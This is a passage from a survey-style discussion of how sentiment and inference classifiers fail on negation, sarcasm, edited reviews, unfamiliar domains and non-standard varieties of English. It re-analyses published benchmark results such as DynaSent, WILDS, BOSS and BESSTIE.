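| Feature | Sentences | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No sentiment | 214 | The president will hold a talk tomorrow. |
| Mixed sentiment | 185 | Nearly a third contain a "but" clause |
| Non-standard spelling, hashtags | 180 | #imtiredof this SNOW and COLD weather!!! |
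| Desirable element | 144 | It had a pool. |
| Idiom | 132 | Madonna can't act a lick. |
| Strong opinion | 122 | Better at putting you to sleep than a sound machine. |
| Negation | 97 | It was not good. |
| World knowledge | 81 | Adam Sandler is to Gary Cooper what a gnat is to a racehorse. |
| Amplifier | 79 | It's an awfully derivative story. |
| Comparison | 68 | It was better than the first hotel. |
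| Sarcasm or irony | 58 | If Melville is creatively a great whale, this film is canned tuna. |
| Shifter (a verb that reverses sentiment) | 50 | We miss the quirky amazement... |
| Emoji | 46 | More than half are a cheerful emoji in a negative text |
| Modality | 38 | Still, I thought it could have been more. |
| Creative word forms | 31 | It was fan-freakin-tastic! |
| Reducer | 13 | It was a lot less hassle. |

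The table counts errors, and Barnes and colleagues do not report how common each feature is among the sentences that the classifiers got right. Sarcasm could account for few errors because it is easy to classify or because it is rare. The table is a good guide to the errors that remain on these datasets, but it can't be used to rank the features by difficulty.

Barnes and colleagues compared negated sentences that the classifiers got right with those they missed. The average distance between the negation and the word it affected was similar, at 2.5 words in the correctly classified sentences and 2.7 in the errors. Negation of a whole clause was more common among the errors, but still uncommon, at 8% compared with 3%. The large difference was in irrelevant negation, where the words carrying the sentiment are outside the negation's scope. It made up 80% of the correctly classified cases and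 25% of the errors.

If the classifiers misclassify a tenth of all sentences with a negation, those two shares imply that they misclassify about 3% of the sentences where the negation is irrelevant and 29% of those where it matters. Barnes and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn to ignore most negations, which usually works because most negations in their data don't affect the sentiment. This would also explain how BERT can classify 91.5% of SST-2's negation sentences correctly and still fail CheckList's tests.

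Barnes and colleagues tested whether the treebank's phrase labels help with such features. They trained one BERT model on the treebank's 8,544 training sentences and another on 155,019 labelled phrases, and compared the two on the challenge set.

| Feature | Trained on sentences (%) | Trained on phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 836 sentences | 23.0 | 31.1 |
| Negation | 23.9 | 38.6 |
| Amplifier | 13.9 | 31.9 |
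| Idiom | 13.7 | 23.1 |
| Comparison | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| Sarcasm or irony | 20.8 | 18.8 |
| Shifter | 33.3 | 24.4 |

The comparison is biased in favour of the phrase-trained model, because the sentence-trained BERT was one of the four classifiers used to pick the treebank's 361 hard sentences and so scores zero on them by construction. BERT's 23.0% is about 192 correct answers, all on the other 475 sentences. The phrase-trained model got about 68 more right, which it could have done by getting 19% of the treebank sentences right and matching BERT on the rest. Retraining BERT on the same training data with a different random seed would probably also have got some of those 361 right.

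On the treebank's ordinary test set, where neither model has this disadvantage, phrase training raised accuracy from 53.0% to 55.1%. Accuracy on negation and amplifiers, whose effects depend on how words combine, improved by 15 and 18 points, while accuracy on comparisons barely changed and accuracy on irony did not improve. So the phrase labels may well have helped with negation, but by less than 15 points.

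### Rewriting a review to reverse its opinion

Another way to test a classifier is to edit a real review just enough to reverse its opinion. Most of the original words stay, so a classifier that relies on words that don't express the opinion will tend to predict the original sentiment.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to edit about 2,400 IMDb film reviews so that the opposite sentiment label became true. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Some replaced adjectives or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others recast a fact as a hope, changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", or suggested sarcasm by putting "realistic" in quotation marks and adding "who are they kidding?"

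The table gives accuracy in percent on 488 original test reviews and their 488 revised versions, for three sets of training data.

| Model | 1,707 originals: original | 1,707 originals: revised | 19,000 originals: original | 19,000 originals: revised | Originals plus revisions (3,414): original | Originals plus revisions (3,414): revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 74.9 | 47.3 | 84.3 | 42.8 | 86.1 | 91.2 |
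| Support vector machine | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.8 | 60.9 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3 | 55.7 | 86.3 | 68.0 | 81.5 | 92.0 |
| ELMo | 81.9 | 66.7 | 86.5 | 64.3 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The two simplest models, Naive Bayes and the support vector machine, look only at which words a review contains. After training on 1,707 original reviews, they did no better than chance on the revised ones. One reason is that the support vector machine gave "romantic" a positive weight and "horror" a negative one, and editors reversing a review's opinion have no reason to change its genre. BERT scored only about five points lower on the revised reviews than on the originals. Training it on more original reviews raised both scores but didn't close the gap.

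Training on both original and revised reviews closed the gap, since the unedited words in each pair appear once with a positive label and once with a negative one. Part of the improvement may come from learning the editors' habits. BERT could distinguish revised reviews from originals 77% of the time, and a BERT model trained only on revised reviews scored 90.8% on revised reviews and 80.4% on originals. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the mixed data also improved accuracy on text that no one had edited. With the same number of training reviews, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

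In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) had three researchers edit the same 488 test reviews to build contrast sets. Each contrast set consists of a test example and minimally edited versions of it, usually with a different correct label. The researchers made the edits without using any model, so that the sets would not depend on one model's quirks. In one review, they changed "I felt quite sick by the end" to "I felt quite happy by the end".

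These edits were harder for BERT than the crowdworkers' edits. With the same set-up as in Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, BERT scored 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited versions, while people scored 94.3% and 93.9%. The human test used a sample of at least 100 reviews, which is enough to make a drop as large as BERT's unlikely but not to rule out a drop of a few points. The crowdworkers' edits may have been easier because they used more obvious words, since "great", "good" and "best" were among their most frequent insertions when making a review positive.

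Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right. BERT's consistency was 77.8%, which, combined with the two accuracies, implies that it got exactly one version right in about 22% of pairs and almost never got both wrong. The two versions have opposite labels, so when BERT got only one right, it had given both the same answer even though the edit reversed the opinion.

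High consistency would not have proved that BERT reads reviews correctly, because no one can write every possible edit. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues describe contrast sets as having "only negative predictive power".

### DynaSent

Potts and colleagues built DynaSent with a model involved at every stage, as in ANLI. It contains 121,634 English sentences, collected in two rounds and labelled positive, negative or neutral.

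The first round of DynaSent used a RoBERTa model trained on existing sentiment datasets to select sentences from Yelp reviews. Half of the selected sentences were ones the model classified as positive in one-star reviews or negative in five-star reviews. Five people labelled each sentence, because a negative review can contain positive sentences. The model's prediction differed from the majority label in 47% of cases. For example, it classified "I was very mistaken, it was much more!" as negative.

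For the second round, they retrained the model with the new sentences and asked crowdworkers to write others that would fool it. The workers succeeded about 19% of the time. Many discovered the same trick of attributing an opinion to someone else and then denying it, as in "They said it would be great, but they ...". This example combines reported opinion, a "but" clause and an implied negation, much like CheckList's sentence about the plane. The trick worked so well that workers wrote dozens of near copies, and a model could learn the pattern as a new cue. The team therefore had later workers edit real Yelp sentences, and used only the edited sentences for testing.

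| Average F1 on the test sentences | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 33.3 | 56.8 |
| Second model | 81.4 | 33.3 |
| Human annotators | 88.0 | 90.0 |

The scores of 33.3 are chance level and, like the lowest scores on ANLI, reflect how the researchers chose the test sentences. On the second round, the first model scored 23 points higher than the second model despite having less training on difficult sentences, because no one had chosen that round's test sentences to make it fail. On the first round, the second model scored within seven points of humans.

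### Negation and sarcasm in language models, 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of prompted language models mostly measure negation and sarcasm through tasks other than sentiment analysis. *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (2026) does test sentiment, applying zero-shot models, which are given no task-specific training examples, to seven datasets of developers' writing. Fine-tuned models made fewer errors than every zero-shot model on four of the seven.

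Of 68 texts that the zero-shot models commonly misclassified, 44 had the label "neutral". Fifteen were polar facts, which are factual statements of something good or bad, and six involved politeness, such as a routine "Thanks!" Only three involved humour, irony or sarcasm, and three reported someone else's opinion. As in the error counts of Barnes and colleagues, the boundary of "neutral" causes more errors than any figure of speech. But developers may not use much sarcasm when they write about code, so the low count is weak evidence that the models interpret it correctly.

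Detecting sarcasm is a separate task from classifying sentiment. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 performed at roughly human level on sentiment but had difficulty with sarcasm. *Commander-GPT* (2025), which uses posts that combine text and images, reports that models often take words literally. One method missed the sarcasm in "the pa welcome center is hopping today", which depends on knowing that welcome centres are quiet. In *Sarc7* (2025), where models sort remarks by type of sarcasm, they often labelled deadpan sarcasm as sincere. They also mislabelled sincere remarks as sarcastic, and the most common wrong label was usually "deadpan".

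A model that misses sarcasm will often get the sentiment wrong because it reads mock praise as sincere. It can still score better on sentiment than on sarcasm detection, since a sarcastic complaint may also include a literal one that makes the sentiment clear.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested negation in question answering. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, they took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The average rates at which eight models repeated their original answer ranged from 37% to 71%, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 52%. The open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

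*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in six smaller open models tested on unfinished sentences. The models rated the right ending as more likely for 92% to 97% of positive sentences but only 45% to 58% of negated ones, and produced continuations such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird." Adding the negation moved the probabilities in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but in the bird example the strong association between flying and birds outweighed this effect. When Zhou and colleagues disabled part of the processing in the later layers, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%.

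These figures don't measure sentiment errors. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. But reviewers often write "not good", and a sentiment classifier has only two or three labels to choose from. None of these studies reports how a current model handles CheckList's sentence about the plane. They do make it plausible that a strongly positive word could outweigh a negation in sentiment analysis too, as "fly" outweighed "cannot".

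Two further studies show how much the form of the test matters for small models. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tested models of similar size on the same inference items involving negation. Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 were reliable, while Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 gave the same answer to nearly every item. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave models ten examples and then asked them to mark the scope of negations in sentences from reviews. Qwen3-4B got 76% right when copying out the words in the scope, 33% when giving only the last word, and none when writing a string of zeros and ones. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect a failure to follow the format.

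Researchers have also tried to reduce this weakness with extra training. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) trained smaller models to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation, which improved their results on a question-answering test about negation by 1.8% to 9.1%.

In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) trained text encoders, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that software can compare meanings, on sentences paired with negated and hedged versions. Before this training, one widely used encoder gave "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" a similarity of 0.81, where 1 is the maximum. Afterward, the figure was 0.39. Scores on sentiment datasets rose substantially, though none of the training examples had sentiment labels. Truong and colleagues attribute this to how often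 people use negation to express negative opinions. However, the encoder's average score on document search fell from 43.1 to 35.8.

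## Gaps between domains, genres and topics

A classifier that handles negation well in film reviews may do badly on tweets or company news, where the vocabulary, the sentence length and even the meaning of "positive" can differ. Researchers describe these differences with three overlapping terms. A domain is the setting a text comes from, such as product reviews, contracts or Twitter. A genre is a kind of text with its own form and purpose, such as a travel guide or a telephone conversation. A topic is what the text is about, and it can vary within a domain, since product reviews cover both shoes and software. Researchers use these terms loosely. For example, one of MNLI's ten "genres" is a single document, the 9/11 Commission's report, and another is *Slate*, a magazine on many topics.

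### Unfamiliar text or harder text?

Two genres within MNLI share the same labelling rules, but a separate dataset of contracts differs from MNLI in its rules, annotators, text length and mix of labels. A lower score on the contracts could therefore come from unfamiliar text, different rules or harder items.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on data unlike their training data, recommends a comparison that separates unfamiliarity from difficulty. Researchers train a second model on the new domain and test both models there. Let A(S, T) be the accuracy of a model trained on domain S and tested on domain T. The drop that papers usually report then has two parts:

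A(S, S) − A(S, T) = [A(S, S) − A(T, T)] + [A(T, T) − A(S, T)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the domains when each model has the right training data. The second is the performance lost by training on the wrong domain.

Differences in difficulty between domains can cancel out the effect of training on other domains. In one *WILDS* experiment, BERT predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews, from one to five. After training on books, films and television, kitchen goods and electronics, it scored 75.4% on those categories and 75.2% on clothing, shoes and jewellery, which were not in its training data. A model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on them. Clothing reviews were therefore 7.6 points easier, but training on other categories lowered the score on them by 7.8 points, leaving a gap of only 0.2 points.

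The gap was 2.0 points for pet supplies and small or absent for most other categories, though some of the comparison models had less training data, which would make the gap look smaller. Variety in the training data also helped, since a model trained on the same number of reviews, but only of books, did worse in 20 of 23 unseen categories, usually by one to three points. The Kindle Store, which sells e-books, was one of the three exceptions.

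### Genres within MNLI

The next table gives accuracy by genre for three models that predate BERT. CBOW adds up word representations and ignores word order, the BiLSTM reads each sentence in both directions, and ESIM also compares the two sentences word by word. The ESIM and CBOW figures come from Williams and colleagues. The BiLSTM figures come from *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) and are for a model that was also trained on SNLI. "Agreement" is how often a single annotator's label matches the gold label.

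| Genre | In training data? | Agreement (%) | ESIM (%) | CBOW (%) | BiLSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Yes | 87.4 | 74.8 | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| Travel | Yes | 89.9 | 73.7 | 64.6 | 66.8 |
| Fiction | Yes | 89.4 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 66.8 |
| Telephone | Yes | 88.3 | 72.2 | 63.7 | 67.7 |
| *Slate* | Yes | 87.1 | 67.9 | 60.6 | 68.4 |
| Fundraising letters | No | 90.1 | 74.7 | 68.3 | 66.4 |
| 9/11 report | No | 90.1 | 71.9 | 63.2 | 68.5 |
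| Writing on linguistics | No | 87.3 | 71.9 | 62.7 | 67.2 |
| Oxford non-fiction | No | 88.1 | 71.7 | 62.8 | 66.7 |
| Face-to-face | No | 89.5 | 71.2 | 66.3 | 67.5 |

Each genre has 2,000 test items, so each score has a margin of error of about two points. ESIM scored nearly seven points lower on *Slate* than on government documents, its best genre, and that gap is too large to be chance. Williams and colleagues attribute *Slate*'s difficulty to the magazine's wide range of topics. But *Slate* was the BiLSTM's second-best genre, and that model's ten scores are no further apart than chance would produce. Disagreement over labels doesn't explain ESIM's low score either, because annotators agreed almost as little on government documents.

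Whether a genre appeared in the training data made almost no difference to accuracy. ESIM scored 72.3% on the matched test set, which uses the training genres, and 72.1% on the mismatched one, which uses others. In the competition that Nangia and colleagues describe, the gap between the two sets was at most one point for all seven systems, and four did slightly better on the unfamiliar genres. The organisers were surprised, and took the result as a sign that the systems had learned representations of meaning that depended little on the domain. Williams and colleagues expected the gap to grow as models fitted the training genres better, but for the larger BERT model it was still only 0.8 points.

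Label cues would also keep scores similar across genres. The premises change with the genre, but the same group of 387 workers wrote the hypotheses, which contain the cues. Their instructions came in five versions with examples suited to the genre, but the task was always the same. A worker who negated a sentence from a travel guide to make it false would probably do the same with a fundraising letter. A model that treats "never" as a sign of contradiction therefore loses little accuracy when the genre changes. BERT's matched and mismatched scores were nearly equal, yet it got only 12% of the non-entailment items in HANS right.

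SNLI's premises are photo captions, and its workers came from a different platform than MNLI's. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis assume that the three labels mean the same in both datasets because the instructions were so similar. ESIM scored 60.7% on SNLI after training on MNLI, 26 points lower than after training on SNLI (86.7%). The usual comparison, between 72.3% on MNLI and 60.7% on SNLI, shows a gap of only 11.6 points because captions are easier. These figures can't separate the effect of captions from the effect of the different workers' habits, but they show that the near-zero gap between MNLI's genres does not extend to every kind of English text.

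### Scientific papers and contracts

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews a dataset of scientific text that Sadat and Caragea built in 2024 from papers in five areas of computer science. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the dataset, reached an F1 score of 77.2. Llama-2, prompted with three examples, reached 51.8, and Mistral scored lower. Sadat and Caragea estimate human scores at 79.8 for non-experts and 89.3 for experts, so knowledge of the subject probably accounts for part of the difficulty. Moving between areas of computer science lowered RoBERTa's performance by only about 2%. The main difficulty for RoBERTa was the scientific inference itself, even with suitable training data.

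*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest drop on legal text. It introduced BOSS, a benchmark that has one large training dataset and three test sets from other sources for each of five tasks. A T5 model trained on MNLI scored 89.4% on MNLI but 37.1% on ContractNLI, whose premises are contracts, each paired with the same set of hypotheses.

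Unfamiliar legal language may not be the main cause. Two other models, prompted without examples, both scored 46.29% on ContractNLI, which suggests that each gave the same answer to every item. T5 scored even lower. LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, scored 68.2% on the contracts but 32.8% on MNLI, about the same as guessing. LLaMA is unlikely to have understood contracts better than simple sentences. Scores this erratic probably depend heavily on the format of the items and on which label a model outputs most often.

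### From product reviews to films and tweets

For sentiment analysis, Yuan and colleagues trained T5 on Amazon reviews from 29 product categories and tested it on seven datasets. They also measured how similar each dataset's texts were to Amazon's by using a model to convert the texts into vectors and then comparing the average vectors.

| Test set | Texts | Classes | Mean length (words) | Similarity to Amazon (maximum 100) | Accuracy (%) |
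|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 3 | 55 | 100 | 90.9 |
| DSC | Product reviews | 2 | 130 | 86 | 95.6 |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 2 | 229 | 37 | 92.7 |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 3 | 132 | 49 | 89.3 |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 3 | 19 | 34 | 75.2 |
| SemEval | Tweets | 3 | 20 | 25 | 49.9 |
| DynaSent | Sentences chosen or written to fool a model | 3 | 14 | 57 | 47.4 |

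The change from products to films can't explain the lower score on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), because the same model scored 92.7% on IMDb's film reviews. The texts in the two film datasets are about equally similar to Amazon's. But IMDb has long reviews and two classes, while SST has short sentences and a neutral class. Potts and colleagues found that other readers would not call most of the sentences in that class neutral. The three datasets with the lowest scores all consist of short texts and include neutral ones. T5 did worst on DynaSent, even though DynaSent is more similar to Amazon than IMDb is. One would expect this, because DynaSent's sentences were selected for difficulty.

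The BERT models that Kaushik and colleagues trained on unedited IMDb film reviews also scored lower on Amazon reviews (80.0%) and Yelp reviews (85.3%) than on IMDb itself. Those tests had only two classes, so disagreement over a neutral class can't explain most of the loss.

The drops in BOSS are larger than randomly chosen datasets would give. Yuan and colleagues designed it to be difficult because many standard cross-dataset tests no longer showed much of a drop. When several datasets came from one source, they preferred the one on which T5's performance fell most, so BOSS includes SST but not IMDb. SemEval was the only Twitter dataset available, so selection explains less of its low score.

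Yuan and colleagues also varied the model's size, training time and amount of training data. For sentiment, as scores on Amazon improved, scores on the other datasets rose more slowly, so the gap widened. For inference, as MNLI scores improved, ANLI scores first fell and only later rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that weaker models improve on MNLI by learning shortcuts such as word overlap, which lower their ANLI scores, and that stronger models stop relying on them. None of the five methods they tested for making training more robust helped consistently. One of them, which trains the main model together with a second model that relies on known biases in the data, raised accuracy on tweets from 49.9% to 55.0% but cut it on Amazon from 90.9% to 50.7%.

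### Financial news

Word lists for general sentiment do poorly on finance, partly because many words have different meanings there. Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, tested 13 systems on 2,264 financial news sentences that all annotators had labeled the same way. Two popular general-purpose tools, TextBlob and VADER, scored 54.3% and 57.1%. A program that always answered "neutral" would score about 61%, because that share of the sentences is neutral. A word list made for finance scored 64.3%.

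Prompted language models did much better without any training on the task. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93.6%, and Qwen 2.5, with only 3 billion parameters, scored 92.1%. FinBERT-Tone, an encoder built for finance but not trained on this dataset, scored 91.7%. Several other financial encoders reached 97% or more, but at least two had been trained on the same sentences. All these scores are probably higher than they would be on ordinary financial news, because the test leaves out every sentence that annotators disagreed about.

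A different definition of sentiment can make the same domain look much harder. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) cites one earlier study in which prompted GPT models scored 0.79 on financial sentiment and another in which they scored 0.62 on labels derived from market data. The difference is only suggestive because the studies were separate. But Bisharat and Hean also tested whether their systems' readings of 221 earnings announcements matched the next day's share price, and found no significant relation for any system. A positive announcement can disappoint investors who expected more, so a model may classify the text's sentiment correctly and still get the market-based label wrong.

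### Topics in a commercial system

In their case study, Goel and colleagues looked for gaps in the performance of Salesforce's sentiment system by testing it on 172 subsets of the company's own evaluation data, during a three-hour video session with a member of its sentiment team. They could send the system texts and receive its predictions, but could not inspect or retrain the model. The team's main concern was bias, so the session began with words for identity groups, where accuracy did not drop. They then tested topics, building the subsets by searching for topic-specific words.

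Performance fell significantly on 12 of the 172 subsets, with losses of up to 18% on some topics. On a public sentiment dataset from outside the company, the loss was 5%. A team that checked only the public dataset would have missed the larger losses in its own data. The company's regular evaluation already included some texts unlike the training data, but its single overall score had not revealed the weak topics.

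Goel and colleagues give too little detail for a firm estimate. They don't name the topics, give the size of the slices or describe a significance test, and some of 172 slices would score low by chance. They also don't say whether 18% means percentage points or a share of the original score. For a system with 85% accuracy, a loss of 18% of the original score would be about 15 points.

### Differences between reviewers

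Amazon-WILDS, one of the datasets in *WILDS*, treats every reviewer as a separate domain. The model, a smaller version of BERT, predicts star ratings for 75 reviews by each test reviewer, and its training data includes no reviews by these people. The main score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so the model does worse for only a tenth of reviewers.

Average accuracy was 71.9%, but accuracy at the 10th percentile was 53.8%, and accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. Chance explains part of this spread. If the model were equally accurate for everyone, the standard error for 75 reviews would be √(0.719 × 0.281/75), or 5.2 points, and the 10th percentile would be about 65%. If true accuracies follow a bell curve, removing this sampling error from the observed spread raises the 10th percentile only to about 55%, so most of the gap is not due to chance.

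Unfamiliarity with the reviewers explains little of this gap. For reviewers whose other reviews were in the training data, average accuracy was 74.7% and the 10th percentile was 57.3%, about the same gap as for unseen reviewers. A more likely cause is that people use stars differently. One reviewer gave five stars to shoes whose "color fades very quickly", and another gave four to a product that worked well but tilted forward a little. Without knowing a reviewer's habits, even a careful human reader would sometimes guess wrong. Training a separate model for each difficult reviewer would show how much of the gap comes from such habits, but no reviewer writes enough reviews for that. Group DRO helped a lot with MNLI's negation groups, but here its 10th-percentile accuracy was only 53.3%.

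### Have the gaps narrowed for prompted language models?

A prompted model has no single training domain, so the cost of training on the wrong one is undefined. What researchers can measure is how much its accuracy varies between datasets. Yuan and colleagues compared T5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted without examples:

| Test set | T5, fine-tuned on Amazon or MNLI (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|
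| Amazon | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| SST | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| SemEval tweets | 49.9 | 68.3 |
| DynaSent | 47.4 | 74.5 |
| MNLI | 89.4 | 68.8 |
| WANLI (GPT-3 wrote the items) | 63.3 | 49.0 |
| ContractNLI | 37.1 | 50.8 |
| ANLI | 36.2 | 46.8 |

The difference between the best and worst datasets was 44 points for T5 and 17 for GPT-3.5 on sentiment, and 53 and 22 on inference. The sentiment gap was smaller for GPT-3.5 mostly because it did better on unfamiliar data. The inference gap was smaller in large part because GPT-3.5 scored low on MNLI, which is no improvement for users. Size alone did not close the gaps, since a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same Amazon reviews, still scored only 50.9% on tweets. Yuan and colleagues also warn that GPT-3.5's training data may have included some of the test data.

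Later models have narrowed the gap between MNLI and ANLI further, to 14 points for Qwen3.8-27B in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's 2026 results. But ANLI's items were chosen because BERT and RoBERTa got them wrong, so the smaller gap mainly reflects progress on difficult items rather than new domains. Finance offers a more direct comparison, and general-purpose models now match a specialist encoder there if the encoder has not been trained on the dataset used for the test.

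Song and colleagues, however, report that prompting with a few examples can give unstable results across domains, and that small fine-tuned models do better once there are enough labelled examples. *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025) found that three examples markedly improved Qwen and Llama on three financial datasets, while examples made DeepSeek worse on every dataset but one. Where examples help, part of the original gap may have arisen because the model had no information about how that dataset's annotators used the labels.

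Lappin argues that the accuracy of language models on inference still falls quickly outside the domain they were trained on. The out-of-domain tests behind this claim used BERT, whose accuracy fell significantly, and RoBERTa, which lost only about 2%, so they have little bearing on the models of late 2026. Together, the results suggest that the largest gaps have narrowed. The size of the remaining gaps is unclear because none of these studies tests current models on several domains labelled under the same rules.

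## Gaps by who wrote the text and whom it mentions

Researchers use the word "bias" for two separate problems. One is lower accuracy on text written by a particular group, such as reviews by speakers of Indian English. The other is a prediction that changes depending on which group the text mentions, such as a lower sentiment score for a sentence about "my daughter" than for the same sentence about "my son".

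A system can perform worse for some groups of writers without scoring texts differently based on whom they mention, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a sentiment classifier deletes every name and identity word before it classifies a text. Replacing "Amanda" with "Ebony" can never change its output. But the classifier may still treat two negatives as cancelling out, and so misread a speaker of African American English who writes "The room didn't have no problems" to mean that there were none. Now suppose a second classifier handles every dialect equally well but subtracts 0.05 from the score of any text that mentions a Black woman. Replacing "Amanda" with "Ebony" now lowers the score, but a review that drops from 0.90 to 0.85 still counts as positive, so the classifier's accuracy could be the same for every group of writers.

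Measuring a gap by who wrote the text requires correctly labelled texts whose writers' group is known. Researchers can test for a gap by whom the text mentions without labels, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the group mentioned, because both sentences should get the same score, whatever the correct score is.

### National varieties of English

In *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English*, Srirag, Painter and colleagues (2024) collected Google reviews of places in Australian, British and Indian cities, and added a set from New York. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of BERT on some of each country's reviews and tested them on other reviews from the same country. They derived the labels from star ratings in two ways. The table gives the three models' mean F1 score, in percent.

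| Reviews from | One star or five | Two stars or four | Two or four, without the shortest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 93.5 | 86.5 | 86.3 |
| UK | 96.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| Australia | 97.2 | 81.8 | 87.3 |
| India | 95.0 | 75.6 | 82.0 |

The models did better on Indian reviews than on New York reviews when ratings were extreme, but 11 points worse when ratings were moderate. A general inability to read Indian English would have lowered both scores. Short reviews account for part of the gap, which shrinks to about four points without them. The mix of labels may also matter. Four-star reviews outnumber two-star ones by more than five to one in the Indian data and about two to one in the New York data. This F1 score weights both classes equally, so each error on the rarer class lowers it more. Each model was also trained only once per column, and the Australian test with moderate ratings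 had only about 220 reviews.

The same group then built a benchmark from this work. Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *BESSTIE*, kept only the two-star and four-star reviews, added comments from Reddit forums such as "melbourne" and "India", and had native speakers label everything for sentiment and sarcasm. They fine-tuned nine models, from BERT to a version of Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters. These are the mean F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

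| Task | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Sentiment, Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Sarcasm, Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Indian English has the lowest score in every row. The 30-point gap between Indian and Australian reviews is too large for one bad model to explain. Qwen did far worse on the reviews than the other models, averaging 0.45 over the three varieties. But even if it scored zero on Indian reviews and perfectly on Australian ones, the other eight models would still have an average gap of about 20 points. The mix of labels can't explain the gap either, because about three-quarters of the reviews are positive in each country.

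The annotators are harder to rule out as a cause of the gap. Each country had only one main annotator, so a difference between two people's labelling habits would look like a difference between dialects. In a preliminary test that used star ratings as labels, the small version of BERT scored 0.79 on Australian reviews and 0.76 on Indian ones, a gap of only three points. A second annotator relabelled 50 texts per country and agreed with the first about as well for India as for Australia. This is some evidence that the Indian labels are sound, but 50 texts are too few to confirm it.

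Srirag and colleagues also counted dialect features in texts that the best model, Mistral, had misclassified, and found 97 in 90 Indian texts and 9 in 70 Australian texts. This is weak evidence that the features caused the errors, because the study did not count features in the texts Mistral classified correctly, where the Indian texts would presumably also have more than the Australian ones. Many of the reviews may contain little dialect. When an Indian and a British annotator tried to tell the varieties apart in the earlier study, they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

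### Regional sarcasm and prompted models

In *Nek Minit*, Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025) tested prompted models on sarcastic texts, 150 each from the Australian and Indian parts of BESSTIE and 150 from an American dataset. With a basic prompt, Gemma 3 12B recognised the sarcasm in 97% of the American texts, 70% of the Australian and 59% of the Indian.

The models could also answer that more context was needed, which counted as an error. Gemma gave that answer for 43 of the Indian texts and labeled 18 sincere. For the Australian texts, it gave that answer nine times and labeled 36 sincere. It therefore mistook sarcasm for sincerity twice as often in the Australian texts, and its low score on the Indian texts came mostly from requests for context. Web search cut those requests from 43 to four and raised its accuracy on the Indian texts to 85%.

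A five-step prompt that included separating a writer's real beliefs from pretended ones raised accuracy to 100%, 94% and 91%. But every text in the test was sarcastic, so a model that always answered "sarcastic" would score 100%, and some of the improvement could come from the model answering "sarcastic" more often. The American texts also came from a different kind of source, so the original 38-point gap between American and Indian texts is not purely a gap between dialects.

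### Benchmarks rewritten in other dialects

Reviews from two countries differ in subject and length as well as dialect, so researchers have rewritten existing test items by rule to hold the content fixed. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) converts most of GLUE into a form of African American English. Its 11 grammatical rules turn "She studies linguistics" into "She study linguistics" and "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera". A list of 1,988 word pairs, learned from tweets and checked by hand, replaces words such as "sister" with "sista".

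African American English speakers in Atlanta then checked a sample of the rewritten items, approving each one or writing their own version. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy, averaged over three runs, after fine-tuning on standard English.

| Benchmark | Standard English (%) | Rewritten by rule (%) | Checked by speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.6 | 92.4 | 92.0 |
| MNLI | 83.6 | 82.8 | 82.1 |

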